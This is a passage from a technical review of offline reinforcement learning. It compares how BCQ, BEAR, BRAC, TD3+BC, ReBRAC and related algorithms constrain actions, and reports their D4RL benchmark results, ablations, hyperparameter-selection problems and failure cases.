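Adjusting the multiplier automatically always made the KL version unstable, which was part of the problem. Kumar and colleagues then searched extensively for the best fixed multiplier on those two robots. The KL version became stable but still did worse than the MMD version, which they had tuned much less.

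Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result on six D4RL datasets, with three seeds each. The KL and MMD versions of their algorithm performed similarly on Hopper's random and medium-replay data. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the KL version was slightly better on medium data and far better on medium-expert data, where the MMD version did not beat behavior cloning.

The data may explain much of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues used data from one partly trained policy, whose actions in each state form a single cluster. Medium-expert data comes from two policies, so a state can have two clusters of actions, and the MMD can be lowest for actions between them. The algorithms also differ. Zhang and colleagues compute an upper bound on the KL divergence with a formula, which is less noisy than estimating the divergence from samples, as earlier methods did. Together, the two ablations suggest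 that the MMD is adequate when the data has one cluster of actions in each state, but they don't show that a support constraint is better than a density constraint in general.

### Sample size and Q-value accuracy

Kumar and colleagues also compared samples of four and ten actions for the MMD, averaging the returns on Hopper and Walker2d. Four was consistently better, though not by much. They take this as evidence that small samples make the constraint less restrictive. That agrees with the calculation above, but the number of samples also changes how noisy the penalty is, which could also explain the improvement.

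Kumar and colleagues checked the critics on medium-quality data by subtracting the returns the policies earned from the predicted Q-values. On Walker2d, BCQ's Q-values diverged downwards and underestimated the returns, while BEAR's stayed closer to them. On Ant the two were about equal, with BEAR's values slightly lower. BCQ's Q-values were also less stable than BEAR's during training on three robots, especially Walker2d. Fujimoto and colleagues had found BCQ's values stable on their own datasets, so this weakness may depend on the data or the settings.

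### Limits that the BEAR paper acknowledges

BEAR's performance sometimes declines in long training runs. Kumar and colleagues suggest developing a rule for stopping early, as in supervised learning, where training stops when the error on held-out data begins to rise. Offline reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent of held-out error, because checking the policy properly requires running it.

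They also say that constraining actions can be too cautious compared with constraining states directly, especially when the data come from a mixture of policies. In his blog post, Kumar calls learning from an arbitrary mixture of policies an open problem and notes that such mixtures are more likely in practice.

BEAR's distance measure also limits it. Kernels often measure distance poorly when actions have many dimensions, and Kumar and colleagues left a theoretically sound way to match supports in such spaces to future research.

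### Instability on the Adroit hand tasks

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found much worse declines on Adroit in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Adroit is a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. They tried BEAR's recommended kernels and bandwidths, with an MMD threshold of 0.07 and 100 candidate actions at evaluation.

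In five of the six examples that Wu, Zhai and colleagues plotted, BEAR's return peaked very early in training and then fell, sometimes back to where it started. Each fall began within about five epochs of the target Q-values rising far above the average return. Learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 all led to the same divergence. They attribute it to backups from out-of-distribution states and actions. They consider BEAR's constraint helpful but imperfect, because some out-of-distribution actions get past the MMD penalty.

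Their algorithm, UWAC, keeps BEAR's penalty and adds a measure of uncertainty. The critics use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and 100 passes with different parts switched off give 100 values for the same action. UWAC multiplies the critic's squared error by

$$\frac{\beta}{\text{Var}[Q(s',a')]}$$

where $\text{Var}$ is the variance of those values and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1.6$, a target with a variance of 1.6 has a weight of 1, and one with a variance of 16 has a weight of 0.1. The weight cannot exceed 1.5. The actor's objective uses the same kind of weight, so the actor gains less from actions whose values are uncertain.

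Wu, Zhai and colleagues tested how well this variance separates logged actions from random ones on expert data from Walker2d. It scored 0.845, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it is useful but far from reliable. The table gives normalised scores on Adroit's human demonstrations, where the data are narrowest.

| Task | Cloning | BCQ | BEAR | UWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 34.4 | 68.9 | −1.0 | 65.0 |
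| Hammer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Door | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 10.7 |
| Moving a ball | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

On the pen task, BEAR did worse than random actions, while cloning scored 34.4 and BCQ did slightly better than UWAC. No method made much progress on the other three tasks. On the much larger Adroit datasets from an expert policy, BEAR did well, scoring between 98.6 and 127.3, and UWAC was only slightly better. UWAC also beat BEAR on 13 of the 15 locomotion datasets, all except HalfCheetah's random data and Walker2d's medium data.

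Stable values alone do not explain the gains on Adroit. Wu, Zhai and colleagues also tested BEAR with spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the critic's values can change. The Q-values stayed stable, but the policy was often much worse than the original BEAR's, and adding dropout without the uncertainty weights did not fix this.

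## Independent tests of the design choices

BCQ and BEAR differ in how they keep actions near the data, how many critics they train, and whether the constraint's strength adjusts automatically. Comparing the finished algorithms cannot show which of these choices matters. In 2019, Wu and colleagues therefore rebuilt both in a common framework, Behavior Regularized Actor Critic (BRAC), and changed one choice at a time.

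### Both algorithms in one framework

BRAC starts from an ordinary actor-critic algorithm and subtracts a penalty $\alpha D$, where $D$ is a divergence between the learned policy and a model of the behaviour policy, and $\alpha$ is a weight. Under policy regularisation, only the actor pays the penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha D\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

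Under a value penalty, the critic's target includes it too:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(Q'(s',a') - \alpha D\big(\pi(\cdot|s'), \pi_\beta(\cdot|s')\big)\Big)$$

The value penalty also discourages actions that lead to states where the policy later departs from the data.

In these terms, BEAR is policy regularisation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as $D$, a self-adjusting $\alpha$ and four critics. BCQ has no penalty, so it fits the framework only as an actor restricted to adjusted samples from the cloned policy.

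Wu and colleagues trained SAC online on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and stopped when its return reached 4,000 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on the others. With this partly trained policy they collected five datasets of a million transitions for each robot. One dataset has no added noise. In each of the other four, 40% of the transitions come from the policy with noise, 40% from the policy without noise and 20% from uniformly random actions. The noise differs across these four datasets. In two it is a random action, taken 10% or 30% of the time, and in the other two it is Gaussian with a scale of 0.1 or 0.3.

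For every variant and robot, they tried all 30 combinations of six actor learning rates and five constraint strengths, and kept the one with the best average return in the simulator over the five datasets. The constraint strength was the perturbation range $\Phi$ for BCQ, from 0.005 to 0.5, and the MMD threshold for BEAR, from 0.015 to 1.5.

### What the extra machinery contributed

At BEAR's recommended threshold of 0.05, the multiplier $\alpha$ kept rising during training because the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR therefore behaved like an algorithm with a large fixed penalty. A fixed $\alpha$ from the grid search did slightly but consistently better than the self-adjusting one.

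The number of critics and the way their values were combined mattered less than one would expect from the designs of BCQ and BEAR. Training with a single critic sometimes failed on Walker2d. Using two critics fixed this, and using four added little. Taking the minimum of two critics did slightly better than the 0.75/0.25 mixture in BCQ and BEAR, except on Hopper. Value penalties usually did slightly better than policy regularisation, though they were a little more sensitive to their settings.

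The table averages Wu and colleagues' raw returns over the five datasets for each robot.

| Robot | Partly trained policy | Cloning | BCQ | BEAR | MMD, fixed weight, actor only | KL, fixed weight, actor only | KL, fixed weight, value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,251 | 1,781 | 2,015 | 2,412 | 2,233 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,908 | 5,559 | 5,326 | 6,168 | 6,074 | 6,169 |
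| Hopper | 1,202 | 559 | 1,603 | 1,476 | 1,902 | 2,040 | 2,389 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 1,205 | 1,959 | 2,536 | 2,857 | 2,860 | 3,096 |

Fixed-weight MMD is essentially BEAR without its extra parts, and it beat BEAR on all four robots. BEAR's Hopper average includes a score of 0 on the noise-free data, where its Q-values probably diverged. Its average on the other four Hopper datasets is 1,845, higher than BCQ's.

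BCQ beat the partly trained policy on all 20 datasets but trailed the KL value penalty on every one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning more of BCQ's settings might improve its results. BCQ beat BEAR on four of the five HalfCheetah datasets, but HalfCheetah is a weak test of any constraint. SAC with no constraint averaged 5,883 there, more than either algorithm, though it failed on the other three robots.

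### Why support matching did not help

Wu and colleagues compared four penalties: the MMD, a KL divergence computed from a cloned policy, and a KL divergence and a Wasserstein distance that a second network estimates without a cloned policy. None was consistently better than the others, although only the MMD was supposed to approximate a support constraint. They also briefly tried two divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit.

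Wu and colleagues conjecture that noise in the behaviour policy mostly adds variety to the states in the data, with little variety of actions in any one state. A walking robot that acts at random soon stumbles into postures that the trained policy never reaches, so the log contains good actions in upright states and random actions in falling states, but few states with both. If each state has only a narrow cluster of actions, staying within the support and matching the density are nearly equivalent. They expect the difference to matter in small state spaces and single-decision problems, where the same state recurs with many different actions. They did not test the conjecture, but it fits Singh and colleagues' later finding that D4RL's datasets are not very uneven.

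BEAR's original ablation favoured the MMD over a KL constraint. Wu and colleagues nearly reached the same conclusion because their first experiments tested the KL divergence with settings that suited the MMD. When they tuned the actor's learning rate and the penalty weight separately for each divergence, the difference disappeared.

This explains only part of the disagreement, because the BEAR experiments did tune the KL multiplier. But Wu and colleagues compared the penalties on 20 datasets and used the same hyperparameter search for each, so their finding that a well-tuned KL penalty can match the MMD is stronger evidence than the BEAR result.

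### Scores on the D4RL benchmark

Fu and colleagues published D4RL scores for both algorithms in 2020, using public code with default settings wherever possible, 500,000 training steps and three random seeds. The 2022 version of the *d3rlpy* paper reports scores for separate implementations of both, trained for the same number of steps with ten seeds. Both sets of scores are from the first release of the locomotion data. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

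| Dataset | Cloning, 2020 | BCQ, 2020 | BCQ, 2022 | BEAR, 2020 | BEAR, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 ± 0.0 | 25.1 | 2.3 ± 0.0 |
| Hopper random | 9.8 | 10.6 | 10.5 ± 0.2 | 11.4 | 10.1 ± 0.2 |
| Walker2d random | 1.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 ± 1.5 | 7.3 | 4.6 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.1 | 40.7 | 40.1 ± 0.5 | 41.7 | 36.6 ± 0.9 |
| Hopper medium | 29.0 | 54.5 | 52.5 ± 22.8 | 52.1 | 34.8 ± 8.0 |
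| Walker2d medium | 6.6 | 53.1 | 47.7 ± 7.8 | 59.1 | 57.4 ± 10.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 38.4 | 38.2 | 39.0 ± 1.9 | 38.6 | 37.1 ± 2.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.8 | 33.1 | 16.1 ± 7.7 | 33.7 | 27.8 ± 6.3 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 11.3 | 15.0 | 15.2 ± 4.6 | 19.2 | 13.6 ± 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 35.8 | 64.7 | 60.1 ± 11.1 | 53.4 | 45.4 ± 7.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 111.9 | 110.9 | 111.5 ± 2.8 | 96.3 | 77.8 ± 19.9 |
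| Walker2d medium-expert | 6.4 | 57.5 | 43.6 ± 14.0 | 40.1 | 59.1 ± 9.6 |
| Average | 25.1 | 40.5 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 33.9 |

Both algorithms clearly improve on behavior cloning overall, but the scores don't show that either is better. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, BCQ scored 17 points higher than BEAR in 2020 and 16 points lower in 2022.

Variation between random seeds accounts for some of this. BCQ's standard deviation on Hopper's medium data is 22.8 points, so a three-seed average has a standard error of about 13 points. The 2020 gap between BCQ and BEAR on that dataset is 2.4 points.

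BEAR scored 25.1 on HalfCheetah's random data in 2020 but 2.3 in 2022, and different random seeds cannot explain the gap. The *d3rlpy* researchers also got 2.3 when they ran BEAR's original code with the settings recommended on its GitHub page. On Hopper's medium data, that code scored 30.8, compared with 52.1 in 2020. The researchers call the discrepancies in their reproductions trivial, but BEAR's discrepancies on these two datasets are not. The most likely cause is different settings, so users may not get scores close to those from 2020.

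The next table shows Fu and colleagues' 2020 scores on a selection of other tasks, and adds SAC trained offline with no constraint. In the maze tasks, a simple ball (point mazes) or a four-legged robot (ant mazes) has to reach a goal.

| Task | Cloning | BCQ | BEAR | SAC, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze, small | 3.8 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 88.2 |
| Point maze, medium | 30.3 | 8.3 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
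| Point maze, large | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.6 | −1.9 |
| Ant maze, small | 65.0 | 78.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant maze, medium, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant maze, large, play | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 23.5 |
| Pen, expert data | 85.1 | 114.9 | 105.9 | 6.1 |
| Hammer, expert data | 125.6 | 107.2 | 127.3 | 25.2 |
| Door, expert data | 34.9 | 99.0 | 103.4 | 7.5 |
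| Moving a ball, expert data | 101.3 | 41.6 | 98.6 | −0.3 |

A constraint is essential on the hand tasks, where the expert data are narrow and SAC learns almost nothing. But it hurts performance in the small point maze, where the logged controller headed for randomly chosen goals. Its actions are a poor guide to reaching the goal used in evaluation, and SAC did far better by not staying close to them. Behavior cloning beat both BCQ and BEAR on all three kitchen tasks.

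Scores for algorithms with the same name also vary between papers on these tasks. BCQ scores 78.9 in the small ant maze here, but Ghasemipour and colleagues' modified version scored 25.5.

### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they could change in an online algorithm to make it work offline. Their answer, TD3+BC, adds a cloning term to the actor's objective in TD3:

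$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

They also rescale each state feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The algorithm compares the actor's action directly with the logged one, without a generative model, candidate actions or a kernel.

Dividing by the average Q-value keeps the balance between the two terms the same at any reward scale. If the average is 200, then $\lambda$ is 0.0125. Moving one torque by 0.2 from its logged value adds a penalty of 0.04, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises the Q-value by more than 3.2.

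The cloning term has the flaw that led BCQ to use a generative model. Suppose again that half the drivers steered left around an obstacle (−0.8) and half steered right (+0.8). The average squared distance from the drivers' actions is 0.64 for driving straight and 1.28 for steering either way. With the same $\lambda$, the actor steers only if the critic rates steering at least 51 points higher than driving straight into the obstacle.

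This flaw had little visible effect on D4RL's locomotion tasks. Fujimoto and Gu trained for a million steps with five seeds on 15 datasets. TD3+BC's normalised scores add up to 979, against 975 for Fisher-BRC (which builds its critic around a model of the behaviour policy), 764 for their rerun of conservative Q-learning (CQL) and 595 for cloning. TD3+BC scored between 97.9 and 112.2 on the three medium-expert mixtures. This may be because the medium and expert policies mostly visit different states, as Wu and colleagues' conjecture would suggest.

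Fujimoto and Gu did not compare TD3+BC with BCQ or BEAR, but the *d3rlpy* benchmark did. On its 12 datasets, TD3+BC averaged 52.7, compared with 36.9 for BCQ and 33.9 for BEAR. It beat both on every dataset except Walker2d's random data, where all three scored below 5. TD3+BC also trained quickly, taking 39 minutes for a million steps, compared with just over two hours for Fisher-BRC and more than four for CQL.

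Without the cloning term, TD3 did badly on everything except some of the random data. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, while 1 (closer to imitation) and 4 (closer to ordinary reinforcement learning) hurt performance on some tasks. Fujimoto and Gu argue that no divergence is better in principle than another for this purpose, and their results on these datasets support that view.

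They also found that every offline algorithm they examined, including their own, could produce a policy with a good average return that still did very badly in some of its ten evaluation episodes. The average also changed a lot between evaluations near the end of training. TD3 trained online was more consistent in both respects. Inconsistency matters most to users who get only one chance to deploy a policy.

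### ReBRAC and newer scores

By 2023, many papers had claimed large gains over TD3+BC, but most also used larger networks and other changes that TD3+BC lacked. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added these changes to TD3+BC. The resulting algorithm, ReBRAC, uses three hidden layers instead of two and layer normalisation in the critic. It uses batches of 1,024 on the locomotion tasks and a discount of 0.999 instead of 0.99 on the ant mazes. It puts a squared-distance penalty in the critic's target as well as the actor's objective, with a separate weight for each.

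Tarasov and colleagues chose the two weights using four seeds and reported results on ten new seeds. They tuned TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL) in the same way. IQL learns without evaluating any action that is not in the dataset. The table gives the average normalised scores.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (18 datasets) | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
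| Ant mazes (6) | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
| Hand tasks (12) | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2020–2022 ones. TD3+BC scores 60.9 on Hopper's medium data here and 99.5 in its original paper, probably because the datasets come from a later release. Still, ReBRAC scored 60.4 and 54.4 in the two large ant mazes, where neither BCQ nor BEAR had scored above 7.

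To find out which changes mattered, Tarasov and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the results over all tasks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| Without the critic's penalty | 71.5 |
| Without the extra layer | 61.9 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 58.3 |
| Without layer normalisation | 38.0 |
| Without the actor's penalty | 11.4 |

The constraint on the actor is necessary, but most of the gain over TD3+BC comes from ordinary changes to the networks and training settings. In the ant mazes, returning to a discount of 0.99 cut the average score from 75.3 to 21.0. Some of the published performance gaps between constraints may therefore be due to differences in the networks. BCQ and BEAR did not get the same upgrades in these comparisons, so how much of their deficit would remain is unknown.

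Locomotion scores have since become a poor way to tell methods apart. Tarasov and colleagues saw no notable progress on these tasks after methods with large ensembles of critics appeared in 2021. The benchmark, D4RL, is still in use. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed CQL so that each target uses a sequence of logged rewards instead of one. The learned values then converge towards those of a policy that follows the behaviour policy part of the time. They report that this method consistently and significantly outperforms single-step methods on D4RL. BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC all use single-step targets. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

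### Choosing settings without a simulator

Almost all the tuned scores above depend on settings chosen by running policies in a simulator, which an offline user doesn't have. Wu and colleagues picked the best of 30 combinations this way, and Tarasov and colleagues did the same for their penalty weights. New seeds protect against a lucky run, but the settings still come from the simulator. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes this practice as usual in offline papers and contrary to the purpose of the field. D4RL's separate tuning tasks were meant to prevent it.

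The right strength of constraint can vary widely even between similar datasets. In BRAC+, Zhang and colleagues set their KL limit to the smallest divergence they could reach plus an allowance. The allowance was 0.2 for Hopper's medium data, 1.0 for Walker2d's and 7.0 for HalfCheetah's, and there is no obvious way to tell from logged transitions which value a new robot would need.

Wu and colleagues found that the critic's own estimates, which would be the easiest substitute for a simulator, did not predict the policy's actual return. They compared the average learned Q-value at the end of training with the return across settings and seeds, and it was not predictive even when the values stayed in a plausible range. A weaker constraint can raise the Q-values by letting the policy find better actions or by letting the critic overrate bad ones, and the average does not distinguish between the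 two.

Tarasov and colleagues measured how much performance is lost without a simulator. They took the settings from their own search and calculated the expected best score if a user could try only a few of them, chosen at random, in the real environment.

| Tasks | Algorithm | 1 trial | 2 trials | 5 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | TD3+BC | 49.8 | 61.0 | 67.8 | – |
| Locomotion | IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
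| Locomotion | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Ant mazes | TD3+BC | 6.9 | 10.7 | 15.5 | – |
| Ant mazes | IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| Ant mazes | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Hand tasks | TD3+BC | 23.6 | 34.6 | 46.4 | – |
| Hand tasks | IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Hand tasks | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

With a single trial, IQL beats ReBRAC on the locomotion and hand tasks, but with ten trials ReBRAC wins everywhere. The one-trial results are closest to real offline use, though they still overstate how well the methods would do there, because the researchers had already narrowed the settings to sensible ones.

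Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from logged data, is the more principled alternative. However, Zhang and Jiang (2021) point out in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it often requires learning another function, which has its own settings to choose. They designed a selection method without such settings and showed that it works on discrete-action benchmarks such as Atari. In continuous control, the critics were not good enough for this method to work well alone, so Zhang and Jiang combined it with off-policy evaluation.

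*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports more hopeful results from a large set of experiments. Offline algorithms were sensitive to their settings, but with a careful choice of algorithm and Q-value estimation method, the researchers could reliably rank policies from logged data and pick one close to the best. However, a user with a new dataset and no simulator has to make those choices before seeing any results.

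## When the constraint fails

BCQ and BEAR limit how far the learned actions depart from the logged ones in each state. This constraint does not account for whether the logged outcomes were typical, which states the policy will reach, or how good the logged actions were. Errors can also build up over a long task even if every action is close to the logged ones. Tuning the strength of the constraint cannot fully solve any of these problems.

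### Rare states and lucky outcomes

If a state appears only once in the log, its logged action passes any cutoff on action probability, even if the outcome was lucky. Suppose the action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the log happens to record the 10. BCQL and the tabular form of BEAR then value the action at 10 instead of its expected reward of 1, and backups carry this overestimate to every earlier state from which the agent can reach this one.

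A cutoff on action probability doesn't keep the agent out of rarely visited states, because a series of common actions can lead to one. Consider a game in which the player can either stop at once for a guaranteed reward of 2 or make ten left-or-right choices. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences leads to a different end state, which pays 10 with a probability of 10%, so playing on is worth 1 on average. In a log of 2,048 episodes, the behaviour policy stopped immediately half the time and otherwise chose left or right at random.

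Each end state appears in the log about once, and every recorded visit to about 40 of them gave a reward of 10. BCQL therefore estimates that playing on is worth 10, goes to one of these 40 states and earns 1 on average. The behaviour policy averaged 1.5, and stopping every time would have earned 2. The behaviour policy chose each action on the way to the end state with a probability of 50%, so a moderate cutoff would not have prevented the mistake.

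Liu and colleagues built a similar problem, a "combination lock" ten steps long, and trained each algorithm on 100 datasets of each sample size. BCQL did badly whether its cutoff was zero or higher. Their own algorithms found the optimal policy when the data covered it. These algorithms use a filter that sets the value of any state-action pair seen fewer than ten times to zero. In the game above, this rule would give the end states a value of zero, so the agent would stop and collect 2.

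Ten visits reduce the effect of luck but do not remove it. An action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten, and nothing otherwise, has a 1.3% chance of giving that reward at least four times in ten tries, which would make its estimated value 4 or more. Among 100 such actions, there is a 72% chance that at least one has an estimate this high, and the backup will use it because it takes the maximum.

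#### What the filter guarantees

Let $b$ be the lowest frequency at which a state-action pair counts as covered, and $U$ the highest probability that any policy can give to a single pair at any step. Liu and colleagues compare the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\tilde\pi$ that spends at most a fraction $\epsilon_\zeta$ of its time outside the covered pairs. If the networks can represent the required functions and the frequency estimates are exact, then with high probability the shortfall is at most on the order of

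$$\frac{U}{b}\,\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{V_{\max}\,\epsilon_\zeta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of transitions, $V_{\max}$ the highest possible return, $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\Pi|$ the numbers of Q-functions and policies under consideration. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows.

More data shrink the second term only if they allow a lower cutoff. At a discount of 0.99, a comparison policy that spends 1% of its time outside the covered pairs makes this term equal to $V_{\max}$, so the guarantee is empty. The theorem is useful mainly when some good policy stays almost entirely within well-covered pairs, which is a much weaker requirement than good coverage for every policy.

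#### Tests of the filter

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the state space into 10,000 cells and collected 10,000 transitions from a near-optimal policy that took random actions between 10% and 90% of the time. Unlike BCQL and SPIBB, the filtered algorithm always beat or roughly matched both cloning and unconstrained Q-learning. It needed a higher cutoff when the data was less random.

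The version for continuous actions adds the filter to BCQ. If a second autoencoder rates the next state as unfamiliar, the target is just the reward. On D4RL's medium datasets, this version scored 75.2 on Hopper and 68.1 on Walker2d, compared with BCQ's 54.5 and 53.1, but its 38.4 on HalfCheetah was slightly below BCQ's 40.7.

The filter may not account for all of the gains, because the algorithm also samples more candidates for its targets and does not perturb them. The zero value can also cause problems. It is pessimistic in Hopper and Walker2d, where the agent is rewarded for staying upright, but HalfCheetah's rewards can be negative, so zero can make an unfamiliar state look better than a familiar one.

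The user also has to choose the cutoff, but Liu and colleagues suggest a way to check it without a simulator. The user measures the fraction of logged states in which the policy's chosen action passes the filter. If that fraction is too small, the filter is discarding too much and the user should lower the cutoff.

### Unfamiliar states during deployment

BCQ and BEAR apply their constraints only in logged states, so neither directly limits how far the states visited at deployment differ from the logged ones. When the policy reaches an unfamiliar state, BCQ's generative model has no training data there, so the actions it proposes may not resemble anything the behaviour policy would do. The critics that rank these actions are also extrapolating. Even a small risk at each step accumulates, so a policy with a 99.9% chance of staying in familiar states at each step has only a 37% chance of staying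 in them for 1,000 steps.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how much this matters for implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns without evaluating unlogged actions. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training it online, and tracked how far its actions were from a trained expert's in three groups of states: those in the training data, those in held-out data from the same source, and those the learned policy visited.

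In many of the tasks, online practice reduced the error only in the states that the policy visited, and often left the errors on the training and held-out data unchanged. The error in visited states was the best predictor of the policy's return. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline algorithms may already be very good at finding the best policy for the states the data cover, and that performance depends mostly on what the policy does in other states.

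Online practice supplies data from the states the policy visits, so improvement there is expected. Returns rose without any improvement on the logged states, which is more informative. The squared distance from one expert's action is a rough measure, because a state can have several good actions. The experiment did not include BCQ or BEAR, but neither has a mechanism to make its actions more reliable in unfamiliar states.

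The simplest remedy is broader data. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to expert policies in a large ant maze and a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Performance generally improved with more noise, even though the logged actions got worse, because the data covered more of the states the learned policy would later visit. They advise prioritizing coverage over action quality when collecting data, especially around the states a good policy would visit.

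If no new data are available, the policy can adjust its actions during deployment. In one method they propose, it samples an action and moves it a small step in the direction that raises the critic's value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This resembles the shift that BCQ's perturbation network makes, except that it happens at test time and has no fixed limit. A second method keeps training the policy on the states it encounters, while freezing the critic and penalizing movement away from the original policy. The two methods improved on IQL in many of eight tasks, often by a large margin.

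These gains suggest that a critic can be useful away from its data. In these tasks, its slope was evidently good enough for small steps, even in states the log may not cover. But as Park and colleagues acknowledge, no method can guarantee this for an arbitrary unfamiliar state.

### Uneven data

The earlier maze example showed that a single constraint strength cannot suit data in which the variety of actions differs greatly from state to state. Singh and colleagues call such data heteroskedastic, and argue that realistic datasets are often like this because they combine the behaviour of many people or programs. For example, human drivers nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a motorway in many different ways.

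Their analysis of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, shows how the conflict arises. After one backup, CQL's value for an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \text{ordinary target} - \alpha\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy took 10% of the time. CQL lowers that action's value by $9\alpha$ and raises the values of the other actions by $\alpha$, a relative change of $10\alpha$. For an action that the behaviour policy took 1% of the time, the relative change is $100\alpha$.

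Consider a maze with rooms and narrow hallways, like the one in which Singh and colleagues tested CQL. In a room, the best action has a behaviour probability of 10% and is worth 3 more than the alternatives, so the policy can keep choosing it only if $\alpha$ is below 0.3. In a hallway, the behaviour policy walked into the wall 1% of the time, and the critic overrates that action by 50. Correcting this error requires an $\alpha$ above 0.5, so no single value works in both places.

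The same conflict lies behind Singh and colleagues' theorem that very uneven data leave little room for safe improvement. Let $\zeta$ be the loss, relative to the behaviour policy, that the user is willing to risk. A penalty of strength $\alpha$ is safe enough only if

$$\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{C_{\text{diff}}}}{|\mathcal{D}|} - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\beta)(s)\big] \le \zeta$$

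Here $C_{\text{diff}}$ is the measure of unevenness, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the dataset, and $c$ depends on the numbers of states and actions and the required confidence. If $C_{\text{diff}}$ quadruples, the first term doubles, and $\alpha$ has to rise to compensate, which lowers the largest improvement the theorem allows.

The maze experiment didn't include BCQ or BEAR, but BCQ has a similar problem with its number of candidate actions. If the behaviour policy hit the wall on 1% of hallway steps and the critic overrates that action, a policy with ten candidates has only a 13% chance of getting through 20 steps without hitting it. Using fewer candidates would make the hallway safer but the good action in the room harder to find.

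BEAR has more freedom in principle because it limits the average distance from the data over states. The actor can stay close to the data in the hallways and move further away in the rooms. However, it departs from the data wherever the critic predicts the largest gain, and a large predicted gain may be an error.

D4RL's fairly even datasets are a poor guide to how often this problem occurs in practice. It is more likely in data pooled from many drivers, doctors or robot operators, which is the kind of data offline learning is meant to use.

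### Poor models of the behaviour policy

BCQ and BEAR use a model of the behaviour policy to constrain the learned policy, so errors in the model become errors in the constraint. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to two clusters of actions can assign high probability to actions between them, even if the data contains few such actions.

In the earlier example of drivers steering around an obstacle, half steer at about −0.8 and half at about 0.8. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single Gaussian fitted to all the drivers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.81. Its density is 0.49 for steering straight ahead and 0.30 for steering at 0.8. The true density straight ahead is about $5 \times 10^{-14}$.

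A constraint that relies on this model permits the extrapolation it was meant to prevent. A density cutoff that allows the drivers' actual choices also allows driving into the obstacle. A Kullback–Leibler penalty is 0.49 nats lower for a narrow policy that goes straight than for one that steers to either side. If an algorithm samples candidates from the model, 46% of them fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are almost no data. Among ten candidates, at least one will almost certainly fall in that range, and the critic's value for it is a guess.

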